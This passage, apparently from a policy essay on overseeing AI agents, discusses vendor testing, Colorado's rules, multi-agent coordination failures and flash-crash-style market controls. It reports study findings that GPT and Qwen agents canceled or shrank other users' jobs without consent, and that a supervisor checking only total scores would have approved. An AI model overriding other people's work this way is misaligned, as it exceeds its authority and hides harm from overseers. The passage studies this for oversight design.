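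The vendor could do much of the rest. If 5,000 florists use the same agent, the vendor can test it once for all of them, set safe spending limits by default and watch for unusual behavior across all the shops. This costs each florist very little. Each owner still has to check anything specific to the shop, like its prices and delivery area. But if the vendor's testing misses a fault, all 5,000 shops will have it.

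Crenshaw complains that Colorado has not published an estimate of what its rules will cost and asks for at least twelve months to comply after they become final. The Chamber represents the businesses that would pay, but the request for an estimate is fair, since nobody can tailor a duty to small firms without knowing what it costs them. An estimate might also show that some uses are too expensive to supervise. For example, a florist that can't afford to check an agent's transfers to suppliers can keep making those transfers itself.

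### Harms that no single firm can see

Even if each deployer supervises its own agents well, the agents may produce bad results when they interact. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. The retailer controls all 500 of its own agents, so it can change any of them. In a marketplace with common rules, it controls only its own agents and depends on the operator for the rest. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and some failures can't be prevented by any one organization.

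*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios where people shared something scarce. The scenarios covered four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. The teams did worse than the single agent in every setting, though not with every model and arrangement.

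In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers wanted more work done overnight than their budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 percent. Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, canceled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so a supervisor who looked only at the total score would have approved of it.

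The group orders show why a firm's own records might not reveal the problem. In each scenario, one person had a particular request, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but it could see the message when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. If the two agents belonged to different companies, the first company's records would show that its agent had passed the request on, and the second company's would show an order placed before its agent had read its messages. Both companies might fail to realize that a customer had missed a meal.

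Paliskara and colleagues reran the orders that had failed with Opus 5. Without any changes, 45.5 percent succeeded the second time. Letting only a lead agent check out barely raised the rate, to 47.4 percent, but it reached 73.1 percent when the shared ordering system refused to check out until the agent had read its messages. The control worked best here in the platform, which none of the users' agents ran. In the clinic, by contrast, better instructions to every agent raised the success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. But a company can instruct only its own agents, so even this solution would need a common rule.

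These simulations were designed to create conflict, and competing companies usually couldn't hand their business to one shared agent. The comparison shows how much harm poor coordination can do, but not how often this happens in practice.

Agents can also cause problems without communicating. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of nine agents chose between two services with limited capacity, or waited. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number as an input, and in others each received a different one. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both kinds of group, but the groups completed very different amounts of work. A supervisor who studied one agent's choices would have found almost nothing to explain the difference, which depended on whether the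 agents made the same choice at the same time.

This could happen with the retailer's stock agents. Suppose news breaks that a shoe factory has closed, and fifty retailers' agents, many of them built on the same model, each order three months' supply from the remaining factory. Each order is within its own company's limits and looks prudent, but together the orders empty the warehouse, drive up prices and leave smaller shops with nothing to sell.

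Securities regulators faced a similar problem on May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took almost five months to publish an explanation. They found that one large automated sale of futures had hit an already volatile market, and that other firms' programs had then reacted to the falling prices and to each other. Reviewing any one firm's program would not have revealed these interactions.

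The regulators added controls that apply across the whole market. Exchanges now pause trading in a stock whose price moves too far too fast, whoever caused the move. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a consolidated audit trail, which follows orders across US stock and options markets from start to finish. The trail helps regulators catch a trader who places deceptive orders through one broker and profits through another, even though each broker sees only half of the scheme. The system took more than a decade to complete, and many people objected to its cost and to how much personal information it would collect. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names and addresses to it.

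An online marketplace could likewise require every agent that trades on it to carry an identifier linked to its deployer, keep a common record of orders, and pause sales of a product when orders surge. The marketplace would see all fifty retailers buying the same shoes, which no single retailer could see. But it might also profit from the rush, so somebody would need to supervise it, as the SEC supervises the exchanges. If the retailers' agents emailed the factory directly, only the factory would see all the orders, and it would have little reason to turn them down.
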